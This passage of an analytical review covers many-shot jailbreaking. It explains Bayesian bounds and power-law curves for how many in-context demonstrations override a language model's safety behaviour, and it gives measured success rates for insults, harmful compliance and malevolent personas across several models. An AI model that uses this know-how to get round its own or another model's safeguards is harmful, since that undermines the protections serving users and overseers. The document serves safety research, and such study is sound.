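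But the resulting bound is very weak. If the constant is one in a million, the assumption allows a single token to carry up to 13.8 nats of evidence, which is enough to raise a mode from a prior of one in a million to about even odds. A useful lower bound would need a much tighter limit on the evidence in realistic replies.

### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

Wolf and colleagues proved a similar result for language models without assuming that successive sentences are independent. They give each sentence a score between −1 for very bad behavior and +1 for very good behavior. Their theorem 1 uses four quantities:

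- α is the weight of the ill-behaved mode before any prompt. It plays the role of the prior p.
- β is a lower limit on the average evidence per sentence. If a text of any length comes from the ill-behaved mode, the next sentence from that mode must carry more than β nats on average. This average is the KL divergence between the two modes' distributions for the next sentence.
- γ is a negative number. The average score of the ill-behaved mode is at most γ after any prompt.
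- ε is the distance from γ at which the model counts as misaligned. The average score of the whole model must fall below γ + ε.

If α and β are above zero, there is a prompt with the following number of sentences that makes the model's average score fall below γ + ε:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

With α at one in a million, β = 2 and ε = 0.05, this is 9.1, which rounds up to ten sentences. The formula for two modes gave nine demonstrations for similar values.

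The proof first adds up the evidence from n sentences. If they come from the ill-behaved mode, their total evidence for that mode is more than nβ nats on average. Some sequence of n sentences must reach at least the average, so some prompt is more than e^(nβ) times as likely under the ill-behaved mode as under the well-behaved one.

The next step connects this ratio to behavior. Wolf and colleagues show that, after a prompt s, the average score of the whole model differs from that of the ill-behaved mode by at most:

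2 × ((1 − α)/α) × (probability of s under the well-behaved mode / probability of s under the ill-behaved mode)

The middle factor is the prior odds against the ill-behaved mode, and the last one shrinks as the evidence grows.

Finally, choosing a prompt for which the last factor is below αε/4 makes this difference smaller than ε. By the first step, (1/β) × log(4/(αε)) sentences are enough, which is the length in the theorem. A threshold of αε/2 would also have worked and would have reduced the length to (1/β) × log(2/(αε)).

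Theorem 1 guarantees only that at least one such prompt exists. Another theorem covers prompts drawn at random from the ill-behaved mode, provided the variance of the total evidence grows by less than σ² per sentence. A random prompt then works with probability at least 1 − δ if it is longer than both twice the length in theorem 1 and 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences. The second length can be the larger one if the evidence varies a lot from sentence to sentence.

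### Conversations and best-of-n sampling

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to preset protective prompts, to conversations and to systems that choose among several replies.

In a conversation, the user's text also has to outweigh the model's polite replies. Let β′ be an upper limit on how much evidence a sentence from the well-behaved mode provides for that mode on average. By theorem 3, it is enough if the user's text has the length in theorem 1 plus:

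- β′/β sentences for each sentence in the model's replies,
- one sentence for each of the model's replies, and
- an allowance for random variation, which grows with the square root of the length of a reply.

For example, suppose β′/β is 1.5 and the model has given four polite replies of three sentences each. The user then needs 18 sentences to offset the replies and four more for the turns, plus the allowance for variation. This theorem also assumes, among other things, that any badly behaved sentence is more likely under the ill-behaved mode than under the well-behaved one, whatever came before it.

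In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n replies to the same prompt and a scoring function picks the best-behaved one. The user then sees an insult only if all n replies are insulting. If each reply has a small probability e of being polite, the probability that at least one is polite is about n × e. To keep the overall probability of failure the same, e has to be n times smaller, which takes another log n nats of evidence. Theorem 4 gives the resulting length:

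(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 + log n)

With β = 2, choosing from 100 replies adds 4.6 nats, or just over two sentences. This small gain requires generating 100 times as many replies, and it depends on the theorem's assumption that the scoring function never mistakes an insulting reply for a polite one. However, the gain applies to prompts that were already close to overriding the model. With a weaker prompt that leaves the model polite half the time, choosing the best of 100 replies would almost always produce a polite one.

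### Estimates for Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. To represent the unwanted mode, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on statements displaying an unwanted behavior. One behavior was "agreeableness", where the unwanted mode rejects ideas such as treating other people with kindness and respect.

The theory predicts that the KL divergence between the unwanted mode and the whole model will start near log(1/α), fall by about β with each sentence added to the prompt, and level off near zero, when the two have become almost the same. A straight line fitted to the first few measurements therefore gives estimates of log(1/α) and β. The paper reports possible values of 18 to 30 nats for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 nats per sentence for β. With ε = 0.05, theorem 1 gives a prompt length of two sentences for the most vulnerable combination of these values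 and seven for the least vulnerable.

For agreeableness, log(1/α) divided by β was 3, which predicts that about three sentences will overcome the prior. To check this, the authors sampled replies from the chat model after each sentence of ten prompts and classified them by hand. The model's behavior changed at about the predicted length. For a second behavior, expressing opposition to immigration, they estimated a β about half as large.

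The agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem. The estimates of α and β came from the same chat model and stand-in as the replies used to test them, so the figure of three sentences wasn't a prediction about new conditions. Text from the stand-in can also bring out the unwanted behavior in the chat model within a few sentences even if the model contains no separate mode with a weight of e^−18 or less.

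The estimates of β may also be too high for ordinary demonstrations. They come from text written by a model fine-tuned to express a single attitude, and each sentence of such text may be much stronger evidence than a typical rude dialogue. α and β may also not be independent, since a comparison with the untuned Llama 2 suggested that safety training changes both.

### A theorem counted in demonstrations

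Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, proved a version that counts demonstrations instead of sentences. They also treat the model as a mixture, with a weight λ for a harmful mode and 1 − λ for a safe one. Each reply has a harmfulness between 0 and 1, and the model's risk for a request is the average harmfulness of its replies. Each demonstration pairs a harmful request with the harmful mode's most likely reply to it. The theorem, number 4.5 in their paper, rests on three assumptions:

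- Any request is equally likely under both modes, whatever came before it, so only the replies carry evidence.
- Within each mode, earlier text has no effect on the reply to the current request.
- For every harmful request, the harmful mode's most likely reply carries more than Δ nats of evidence for that mode.

Under these assumptions, the model's risk for a new harmful request comes within ε of the harmful mode's risk if the number of demonstrations k satisfies:

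k ≥ (1/Δ) × (log 2 + log(1/λ) + log(1/ε))

The proof divides the probability of the whole prompt under the safe mode by its probability under the harmful mode. The result is a product of k ratios, one per reply. Each ratio is below e^(−Δ), so the product is below e^(−kΔ). The difference in risk is then at most (2/λ) × e^(−kΔ), and solving for k gives the theorem.

If λ is one in a million, ε is 0.05 and Δ is 2, the theorem requires nine demonstrations, the same number as the formula for two modes. The theorem shows how this number depends on λ and Δ, but Wei and colleagues don't estimate either for any model, so it can't predict the number for a particular model.

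### Enough demonstrations and necessary demonstrations

Both theorems give a sufficient number of examples, but neither shows that fewer would fail, and Wolf and colleagues note that shorter prompts may work in practice. The theorems divide by a lower limit on the evidence, so their counts err on the high side. Determining how many demonstrations are necessary requires an upper limit, such as D_max.

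Suppose every available rude dialogue carries between 0.5 and 5 nats of evidence. Overcoming a prior of one in a million with a tolerated failure probability of 0.05 requires 16.8 nats. That takes at least 4 dialogues, and any 34 are enough. With 4 to 33 dialogues, the outcome depends on which ones are in the prompt.

The theory is therefore consistent with 10 dialogues failing and with 5 succeeding. But if 40 failed or 3 succeeded, either the assumed values would be wrong or the model wouldn't behave like a Bayesian learner with two modes.

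### Is a model a fixed mixture?

Wolf and colleagues argue that any language model is a mixture in a trivial sense, because its training text came from many sources. These can be sorted into a well-behaved group and an ill-behaved group in many ways. If the ill-behaved group includes all text with an occasional insult, α is fairly large but β is small, because much of that text is polite. Restricting the group to relentless abuse makes α smaller and β larger. The theorem holds for every split that meets its conditions, so the split with the shortest sufficient prompt gives the best bound.

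The paper also looks for evidence of separate modes inside LLaMA models. A simple classifier that saw only the internal states of the 7-billion-parameter version could tell desired from undesired statements with an average accuracy of 95% across 100 behaviors. The model therefore represents the difference, but that isn't enough to make its output a mixture, because the softmax that turns internal states into probabilities doesn't preserve sums. The paper's argument for a mixture therefore requires an additional condition on the internal states.

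A model can also have more than two relevant modes. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) analyze a Bayesian learner with any finite number of tasks and find that the speed of learning depends on the competing task hardest to distinguish from the target. Suppose one mode insults everybody and another insults only people who ask about chemistry. No number of demonstrations about chemistry alone can separate these modes. The assistant might then answer a question about history politely even though the courteous mode has become very unlikely.

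The least realistic assumption is that context has no effect within a mode. If it held, ten copies of the same rude dialogue would provide ten times as much evidence as one. But language models readily predict text that repeats something earlier in the prompt, so even the courteous mode would probably assign a high probability to the tenth copy, which would then add almost no evidence. Wolf and colleagues avoid this assumption by letting both modes' predictions depend on earlier text, but they still require each new sentence to add more than β nats of evidence on average.

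### Can the prior be zero?

If the unwanted mode has a prior of exactly zero, no finite amount of evidence can raise its log-odds from minus infinity. Wies and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every task has a prior above some constant. They note that a model could hardly recognize a task whose prior was arbitrarily low.

The theorems require a mode that keeps producing the unwanted behavior and stays distinguishable from the wanted mode. The softmax gives every possible reply a probability above zero, but a tiny probability for each individual insult doesn't guarantee that such a mode exists.

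Tong and colleagues prove that for a task with a positive prior, the prediction error shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, down to a floor that depends on how far the real model departs from an ideal Bayesian one. They also examine tasks with a prior of zero. Demonstrations can't select such a task directly, but the model may still be able to carry it out as a series of steps it knows. For instance, a model that has never seen an insult in Latin might write one in English and then translate it. The errors of the steps add up, so one unreliable step can ruin the result. Even if developers could remove a behavior from a model completely, they would still have to consider whether the model could assemble it from harmless skills.

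### Does every demonstration carry the same evidence?

The formula for two modes assumes that the hundredth demonstration carries as much evidence as the first. The Bayesian formula of Arora and colleagues makes the same assumption, because its fitted coefficient scales the evidence from every demonstration equally. A coefficient of 0.05 would reduce the evidence per demonstration from 2 nats to 0.1 and raise the number of demonstrations needed from nine to 168.

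The evidence per demonstration might also shrink as the prompt grows. Wolf and colleagues show that their approach still works if the evidence in each new sentence falls in proportion to 1/n^η, where n is the length of the prompt so far and η is at least 0 but less than 1. The total evidence then grows roughly in proportion to n^(1−η), which has no upper limit, so a long enough prompt can still overcome the prior.

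The transition point can be much later, though. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a study of how language models infer the structure of a graph from their context, includes a formula for this case. If k demonstrations carry g × k^(1−η) nats in total, the log-odds reach zero at:

k = (log((1 − p)/p) / g)^(1/(1−η))

The table shows the transition point for g = 2, which means that the first demonstration always carries 2 nats.

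| η | Prior of 1 in a million | Prior of 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant evidence) | 7 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 191 |
| 0.75 | 2,277 | 36,431 |

The prior has a much larger effect on the number of demonstrations needed if each demonstration provides less evidence than the last. With constant evidence, squaring the prior doubles the number. With η = 0.5 it multiplies the number by four, and with η = 0.75 by sixteen. An experimenter who measured 2 nats for the first demonstration and assumed constant evidence could underestimate the number needed by a factor of hundreds.

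If the evidence shrinks even faster, the demonstrations may never override the prior. Suppose each demonstration carries half as much evidence as the one before, starting at 2 nats. The total approaches 4 nats but never reaches it, so if the unwanted mode has a prior below about 1.8%, no number of demonstrations could override the model's disposition.

Measurements on a real model favor the view that each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted an equation with the same structure to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The equation adds the prior log-odds to evidence that grows as a power of the number of demonstrations. The model saw up to 128 demonstrations of yes-or-no questions answered as somebody with an unusual personality would, such as a psychopath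 or a moral nihilist. The probability of a matching answer rose slowly at first, then quickly around the transition point, and then leveled off. On held-out data, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

That correlation doesn't show that the equation can predict the effect of longer prompts. Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by altering its internal states, and the data they held out differed in steering strength, not in the number of demonstrations. They also chose behaviors they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 demonstrations. Predicting how many demonstrations a more strongly suppressed behavior needs would mean applying the equation far beyond the range they tested.

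## What many-shot experiments measured

Bigelow and colleagues based their equation on prompts with at most 128 demonstrations. A year earlier, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) had used up to 256 and had tested long written replies as well as yes-or-no answers. Context windows had grown during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. The models in the 2024 study all date from 2023, so its exact numbers are outdated, but later studies still use its measures and compare their curves with its results.

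### Three behaviors and two measures

The study covered three kinds of unwanted behavior:

- Complying with requests that violate AI companies' usage policies. These malicious-use requests fall into four categories: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods.
- Answering yes-or-no questions the way somebody with a malevolent personality would. The traits include psychopathy and narcissism.
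- Insulting a user who has asked an ordinary question. This is almost exactly the case of the courteous assistant, with 568 real questions.

Most of the experiments used Anthropic's model Claude 2.0. For the personality questions, Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They left out Google's models because they couldn't get the token probabilities they needed from them.

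The experiments used two measures. One is the share of sampled replies that are harmful, as judged by a second copy of Claude 2.0. The judge was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 hand-labelled replies to malicious-use requests. The other measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a given harmful reply, averaged over many questions. It shows changes that sampling would miss, and it takes little compute. A language model predicts each token only from the text before it, so one pass over a prompt with 100 exchanges gives the NLL of all 100 replies, from the first, with no demonstrations before it, to the last, with 99.

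### How many demonstrations it took

In their summary, Anil and colleagues report that five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 had a consistent effect. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies to malicious-use requests, including at intermediate numbers of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
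| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

If override means that the unwanted behavior appears in more than half of the replies, it took between 64 and 128 demonstrations for deception and discrimination, and between 128 and 205 for illegal or regulated goods. For violence and hate, 205 weren't enough. The prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the paper reports no plateau up to that length. This is less clear for discrimination, where the rate rose by only three percentage points between 128 and 205 demonstrations.

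Insults took far fewer demonstrations. About eight brought the rate above 50%, although it took 256 to bring it above 90%. Under the two-mode theory, Claude 2.0 may have had a higher prior for insulting people than for helping them deceive others, or each rude dialogue may have provided more evidence. The rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to get all five models to answer as a psychopath would nearly every time.

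Converting the deception rates into log-odds gives a rough estimate of the evidence per demonstration. Between 8 and 16 demonstrations, the log-odds of a harmful reply rose from −4.4 to −2.8, or about 0.2 nats per demonstration. Between 64 and 128 demonstrations, they rose from −0.5 to just above zero, or about 0.009 nats per demonstration. If each demonstration had kept adding 0.2 nats, Claude 2.0 would have reached even odds after about 30 demonstrations instead of roughly 120.

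The rate at eight demonstrations is uncertain because it corresponds to only three harmful replies in 256. Averaging across requests can also make the curve look flatter than it is for any single request. If the model starts giving harmful replies to some requests after 20 demonstrations and to others after 200, the overall rate climbs slowly even though the change is abrupt for each request.

### The power law

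Anil and colleagues found that the average NLL of a harmful reply followed the same kind of curve on all three kinds of task. With n demonstrations in the prompt:

NLL = C × n^(−a) + K

K is the value that the NLL approaches as the number of demonstrations, n, grows without limit. C is the gap between the NLL and K after one demonstration, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The exponent a sets how fast the NLL falls. Each doubling of n divides the gap by 2^a, so the gap halves if a is 1 and shrinks by about 29% if a is 0.5.

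If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − a × log n. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −a. If K is above zero, the line bends and levels off.

The formula doesn't work for a prompt without demonstrations, because n^(−a) is infinite when n is zero. Strictly speaking, the intercept measures how likely the behavior is after one demonstration, though Anil and colleagues describe it as measuring the likelihood with none. Their appendix includes a variant of the curve that stays finite at zero.

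Solving the formula for n gives the number of demonstrations needed to bring the NLL down to a target T:

n = (C / (T − K))^(1/a)

For example, suppa yes-or-no question has the invented values C = 8, a = 1 and K = 0. After one demonstration, the unwanted answer has an NLL of 8 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Override requires a probability of one half, or an NLL of 0.69. That takes 8/0.69 = 11.5 demonstrations, which rounds up to 12. The next table gives the number for other exponents and targets, with the same C and K.

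| Probability of the unwanted answer | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 12 | 134 |
| 90% | 9 | 76 | 5,766 |
| 99% | 29 | 796 | about 634,000 |

The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by raising C. Doubling C multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 2^(1/a), which is 2 if a is 1 and 4 if a is 0.5.

If the NLL has a floor K above zero, some target probabilities can be unreachable. With a = 1 and K = 0.2, override takes 17 demonstrations instead of 12, and no number of demonstrations can raise the probability of the unwanted answer above 82%, where the NLL equals 0.2.

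On the malicious-use requests, the four categories had similar exponents despite their very different content. Anil and colleagues suggest using such curves to forecast how long a prompt has to be before a behavior appears, so that a developer could measure a model on short prompts and estimate its behavior on long ones. The forecast assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and the study shows trends without error bars.

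### Why an override can barely change the NLL

The NLL translates directly into the probability of the unwanted answer for a yes-or-no question, but not for a written reply, because Anil and colleagues add up the NLL of every token in the reply. These totals were in the hundreds of nats for harmful replies to malicious-use requests and above 100 nats for insults.

Most of this is uncertainty about wording. It made up only 6.9 of the 20.7 nats in the earlier example of a single insult, but it grows with the length of the reply. Suppose the unwanted mode has a probability of one in a million, and a 300-token reply in that mode averages 1.3 nats of uncertainty per token. The total is 13.8 nats for the mode plus 390 for the wording, or about 404. If demonstrations raise the mode's probability to one half, the NLL falls by 13.1 nats, or only about 3%, despite the large change in behavior.

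Demonstrations can also lower the part of the negative log-likelihood (NLL) that depends on a reply's wording. They show the model the usual length, layout and vocabulary of the replies, which makes the next one easier to predict. The NLL can therefore fall while the model still refuses nearly every request, and it can keep falling long after the demonstrations have overridden the refusals.

The measurements on Claude 2.0 are consistent with this. With 64 demonstrations, it gave harmful replies to between 14% and 37% of the requests, depending on the category, while the exact replies that the researchers scored still had NLLs in the hundreds. A reply with an NLL of 400 nats has a probability of about one in 10^174. Claude 2.0 could often give harmful replies despite being very unlikely to produce the scored ones, because a harmful reply can be worded in a vast number of ways.

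Setting T to 0.69 in the inverted formula therefore doesn't give the transition point for written replies. Researchers would first have to sample replies to find which NLL corresponds to a harmful rate of 50%. A high floor, K, isn't reassuring either, because for written replies it includes the uncertainty about wording that remains after any number of demonstrations. K can therefore be large even in a model that always complies.

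### Replications

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) repeated the NLL measurements on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from 2024, with up to 48 demonstrations and again found a power law. They divided the NLL of each reply by its number of tokens, which removes the effect of length but not the effect of uncertainty about wording.

On the insults, their results show a large change in behavior alongside a nearly flat NLL curve. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations lowered the NLL per token by at most about 3%. Before any additional training, the same model generally behaved well with zero or four demonstrations, but two other language models that judged its replies rated it highly susceptible at the longest prompts. The replication isn't fully independent, because Panickssery is also an author of the original study and the insults came from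 its dataset.

Anil and colleagues also report a replication, in which a separate part of the team used its own code to test Claude 2.0 on 200 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a public benchmark for attacks on language models. With 128 demonstrations, 31% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 2% for the best of the other automated techniques that HarmBench had tried on Claude 2.0. Success rates in the main experiment ranged from 29% to 65% at the same number of demonstrations. The team thinks the 31% figure may understate the effect, since some categories of the benchmark had too few distinct examples.

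In an independent study, *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024) tested six small open models from 2024, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on unsafe requests in Italian. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 68% with one demonstration to 84% with 32. The negative log-likelihood per token fell in every model, with clear diminishing returns, though the confidence intervals were wide.

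After a single demonstration, these models complied more than 50% of the time on average, while Claude 2.0 needed roughly 120 demonstrations to reach a 50% rate of deception. But the experiment didn't test the models without demonstrations, so it's unclear how much the single demonstration contributed. Some of the models might have complied with many of the requests without it. The two studies also used different requests, languages and judges.

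Pernisi and colleagues found one exception to the upward trend. Gemma 2B, the smallest model, gave fewer unsafe replies with 32 demonstrations than with fewer demonstrations. When they read its replies, they found that many were nonsense, which their automatic judge had counted as safe. A falling rate of unsafe replies can therefore mean that a long prompt has confused the model, and an experimenter who doesn't read the replies could mistake this for better behavior.

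In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) question whether the number of demonstrations is the right variable. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The success rate didn't rise steadily, and it depended more on prompt length than on the number of demonstrations. In most experiments the two grow together, so a curve plotted against the number of demonstrations may partly reflect prompt length.

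### Harmless tasks and larger models

The power law isn't specific to bad behavior. Anil and colleagues gave the model underlying Claude 2.0, before its fine-tuning, demonstrations from six standard sets of questions, including tests of logic, common sense and general knowledge. The NLL of the correct answers also fell as a power law as the number of demonstrations grew.

The similarity between the curves is some evidence that a model learns to produce insults from its prompt the same way it learns any other pattern, but it isn't proof, since different mechanisms can produce similar curves. If the mechanism is the same, it will be hard to stop a model from learning unwanted behavior in context without also making it worse at learning useful tasks in context.

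The researchers then compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. On many tasks, the larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same NLL. With the invented values used earlier, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the number of demonstrations needed for override from 134 to 12. Anil and colleagues therefore worried that larger models might be easier to override.

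Their appendix reports mixed results for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. A formula that gives every model the same exponent fitted the data accurately on two harmless tests, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but not on the psychopathy questions. In that formula, a larger model has a lower floor but learns no faster from its prompt. Whether larger models learn faster in context therefore seems to depend on the task, the model family or both, and extrapolating from these families to much larger models would be a guess.

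### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full many-shot curve for unwanted behavior in a frontier model from 2026. The closest work is *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They showed the model demonstrations of bad answers on one subject, such as reckless financial advice, then asked it a wide range of other questions, many unrelated to that subject. They counted how often its answers were badly misaligned, such as advising a lonely person to cut off all friends and family.

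For Gemini 3.1 Pro they tried seven numbers of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Misaligned answers after financial advice | Misaligned answers after false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

(The seventh, 48 demonstrations, gave 14.1% and 9.4%.)

With financial advice, two demonstrations had as much effect as eight, and 64 had much less. A power law can't produce this decline, and neither can the formula for two modes if every demonstration favors the unwanted one. Liu and colleagues report that refusals were more common with longer prompts. But they used only one set of examples for this test, so they can't tell whether the number of demonstrations, the length of the prompt or the particular examples caused the decline.

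Other models reacted much less. With eight demonstrations, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% to 13% of the time and Kimi K2.5 2% to 6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but the test of those three was small, with 32 answers for each kind of demonstration. A model that misbehaved 5% of the time would have about a one-in-five chance of giving 32 good answers in a row. The test also doesn't show how these models would react to 128 or 256 demonstrations, and Claude 2.0 hardly reacted to eight demonstrations on the malicious-use requests either.

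The study used its longest prompts on open models. Qwen2.5-72B gave no misaligned answers after 128 demonstrations of bad financial advice or false beliefs. Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers in up to 10% of cases, but it did so nearly as often when the same bad advice appeared in quoted documents instead of demonstrations. Most of the open models refused or became incoherent.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal states of two somewhat older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a fixed harmful request. They plotted these states on a map that separates harmful from harmless requests. With one demonstration the state lay in the harmful region, and with 16 it lay entirely in the harmless region. The states for two, four and eight lay in order between these. The internal state thus changed gradually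 over a range in which a count of harmful replies might show little change. However, positions on the map aren't probabilities, so they don't identify the number of demonstrations at which the model's behavior changes.

Results on harmless tasks also suggest that newer models don't all respond to demonstrations the same way. *QCalEval* (2026) tested 17 models on classifying plots from quantum-computing experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 44% correct with no demonstrations to 85% with five. All five Qwen3.5 models did best with one demonstration and got worse with more.

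How many demonstrations help also depends on the task. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested how well language models detect illicit advertising. Most models improved little after 16 to 32 demonstrations when choosing between two labels, but were still improving at 128 when choosing among many.

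## Explanations for the gap between the bounds and the measurements

Wolf and colleagues estimate that two to seven sentences should be enough to change the behavior of Llama 2 13B chat. Claude 2.0, from the same year, took between 64 and 128 demonstrations to give harmful replies to half of the deception requests. The predicted and measured curves also differ in shape. A Bayesian learner with two modes should switch abruptly, but the measured negative log-likelihoods fall gradually, following power laws.

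### The size of the gap

The measurements don't contradict Wolf and colleagues' main theorem, which guarantees only that some short prompt works. The puzzle is why ordinary demonstrations are so much weaker. In Anil and colleagues' tests with deception requests, one reply in 256 was harmful after a single demonstration, or log-odds of −5.5. Reaching even odds took roughly 120 demonstrations, so each one added about 0.05 nats on average. For Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues estimated 5 to 20 nats per sentence, at least 100 times as much.

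Wei and colleagues' theorem covers ordinary demonstrations as well as the best ones. It can hold for Claude 2.0 only if the least evidence any demonstration carries is also very small.

The gap is smaller for some behaviors, such as insulting users. Claude 2.0 did this in more than half of its replies after about eight demonstrations. A prior probability of one in a million and 2 nats of evidence per demonstration would explain that result.

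The raw counts are also hard to compare because demonstrations carry different amounts of evidence. A yes-or-no answer is usually a single token, and if the wanted mode gives the unwanted answer 5% of the time, that answer carries at most log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. A 20-token sentence that carries half a nat per token provides 10 nats. Three sentences of free text can therefore provide as much evidence as ten or more yes-or-no answers.

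Correcting for the units, however, widens the gap for Claude 2.0's replies to harmful requests. The demonstrations contained long replies, so each should have provided more evidence than a single sentence.

### A different shape

The shape is easiest to compare on yes-or-no questions. Suppose the unwanted mode always gives the unwanted answer and the wanted mode almost never does. If L is the log-odds of the unwanted mode, the NLL of the unwanted answer is about:

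NLL = log(1 + e^(−L))

While L is far below zero, the NLL is nearly −L, so each demonstration that carries D nats lowers the NLL by D, and the curve is a straight line on linear axes. Once L is far above zero, the NLL is nearly e^(−L), so each demonstration divides it by e^D, and the curve falls exponentially.

The table compares this learner with a power law that has the same NLL after one demonstration. The learner has a prior of one in a million and gets 2 nats per demonstration, and the power law has an exponent of 1 and no floor.

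| Demonstrations | NLL of the Bayesian learner | NLL under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.00000001 | 0.74 |
| 32 | practically zero | 0.37 |

The Bayesian learner's NLL falls less than the power law's at first, then much more steeply. Between 8 and 16 demonstrations, it shrinks by a factor of about eight million, while the power law's halves.

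Anil and colleagues saw no such collapse on the personality questions. With enough demonstrations, the curves of all five models became straight lines on logarithmic axes, as power laws do. If the unwanted mode gave the unwanted answer only 95% of the time, the collapse would stop at an NLL of 0.05, but the curve would then be flat instead of following a power law.

An explanation therefore has to account for both the large number of demonstrations and the slow decline.

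### Evidence that accumulates slowly

One explanation is that each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before, as in the equation of Bigelow and colleagues. In full, it is:

log-odds = a × m + b + g × N^(1−α)

- N is the number of demonstrations.
- b is the log-odds of the unwanted behavior before any demonstration.
- g is the evidence from the first demonstration, in nats.
- α sets how quickly the evidence per demonstration shrinks. It has the same role as η in the earlier formula for shrinking evidence, and isn't the weight that Wolf and colleagues call α.
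- m is the strength of activation steering, and a is the number of nats that each unit of steering adds.

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Bigelow and colleagues found the vector for a personality by taking the average activations for answers that match it and subtracting the average for answers that don't. Adding m times this vector pushes the model toward the personality if m is positive and away from it if m is negative. In the equation, steering changes the starting point to which the demonstrations add evidence.

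Setting the log-odds to zero gives the transition point:

N = (−(a × m + b) / g)^(1/(1−α))

Without steering, m is 0. If b = −6, g = 1 and α = 0.5, the transition point is 6², or 36 demonstrations. If b = −12, it is 12², or 144. The 36th demonstration adds about 0.08 nats, compared with 1 nat for the first. Steering that adds 3 nats would lower the transition point from 36 to 9, and removing 3 nats would raise it to 81.

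Bigelow and colleagues assume the slowdown, based on measured power laws that include those of Anil and colleagues. If the NLL of the nth example exceeds its floor by A/n^α, the total excess over N examples is roughly proportional to N^(1−α). If each example gave an ideal learner the same evidence, the total would be proportional to N. They therefore multiply the ideal learner's evidence by a discount proportional to N^(−α), which describes the slowdown but doesn't explain it.

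The finished equation doesn't reproduce a power law exactly, either. With b = −6, g = 1 and α = 0.5, the NLL of the unwanted answer is 0.69 after 36 demonstrations, 0.0025 after 144 and about 0.00000002 after 576. Each step quadruples the number of demonstrations, so a power law without a floor would divide the NLL by the same factor both times. Instead, the NLL falls by a factor of about 280 and then by more than 100,000. It still collapses, though later than with constant evidence.

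### How well the equation fits

The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each personality or attitude. "Yes" was the matching answer to half the questions in each set, so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing. Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, at each of 29 steering strengths, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination. They fitted the equation's four constants to the resulting 725 averages for each set of questions.

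To test the equation, they repeatedly left out a few neighboring steering strengths, fitted the constants to the rest and predicted the missing results. The average correlation of 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B comes from this procedure. The predicted transition points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97, compared with 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B, two other small models.

Steering provides evidence for this explanation beyond the curve fit. If a model's behavior depends on a starting point plus accumulated evidence, changing the starting point by steering should move the curve left or right (when plotted against N^(1−α)) without changing its shape. The measured curves moved this way over a moderate range of steering strengths. Very strong steering made the models incoherent and pushed the probabilities toward 50%, regardless of the demonstrations.

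The number of demonstrations varied widely between models and tasks. Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personalities after only a few, so the gap is small for that model on these questions. Llama 3.1 8B needed substantially more demonstrations to learn swapped meanings for the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" than to match the personalities. The equation fitted both cases well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.96, but its constants have to be measured again each time.

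### A constant discount on the evidence

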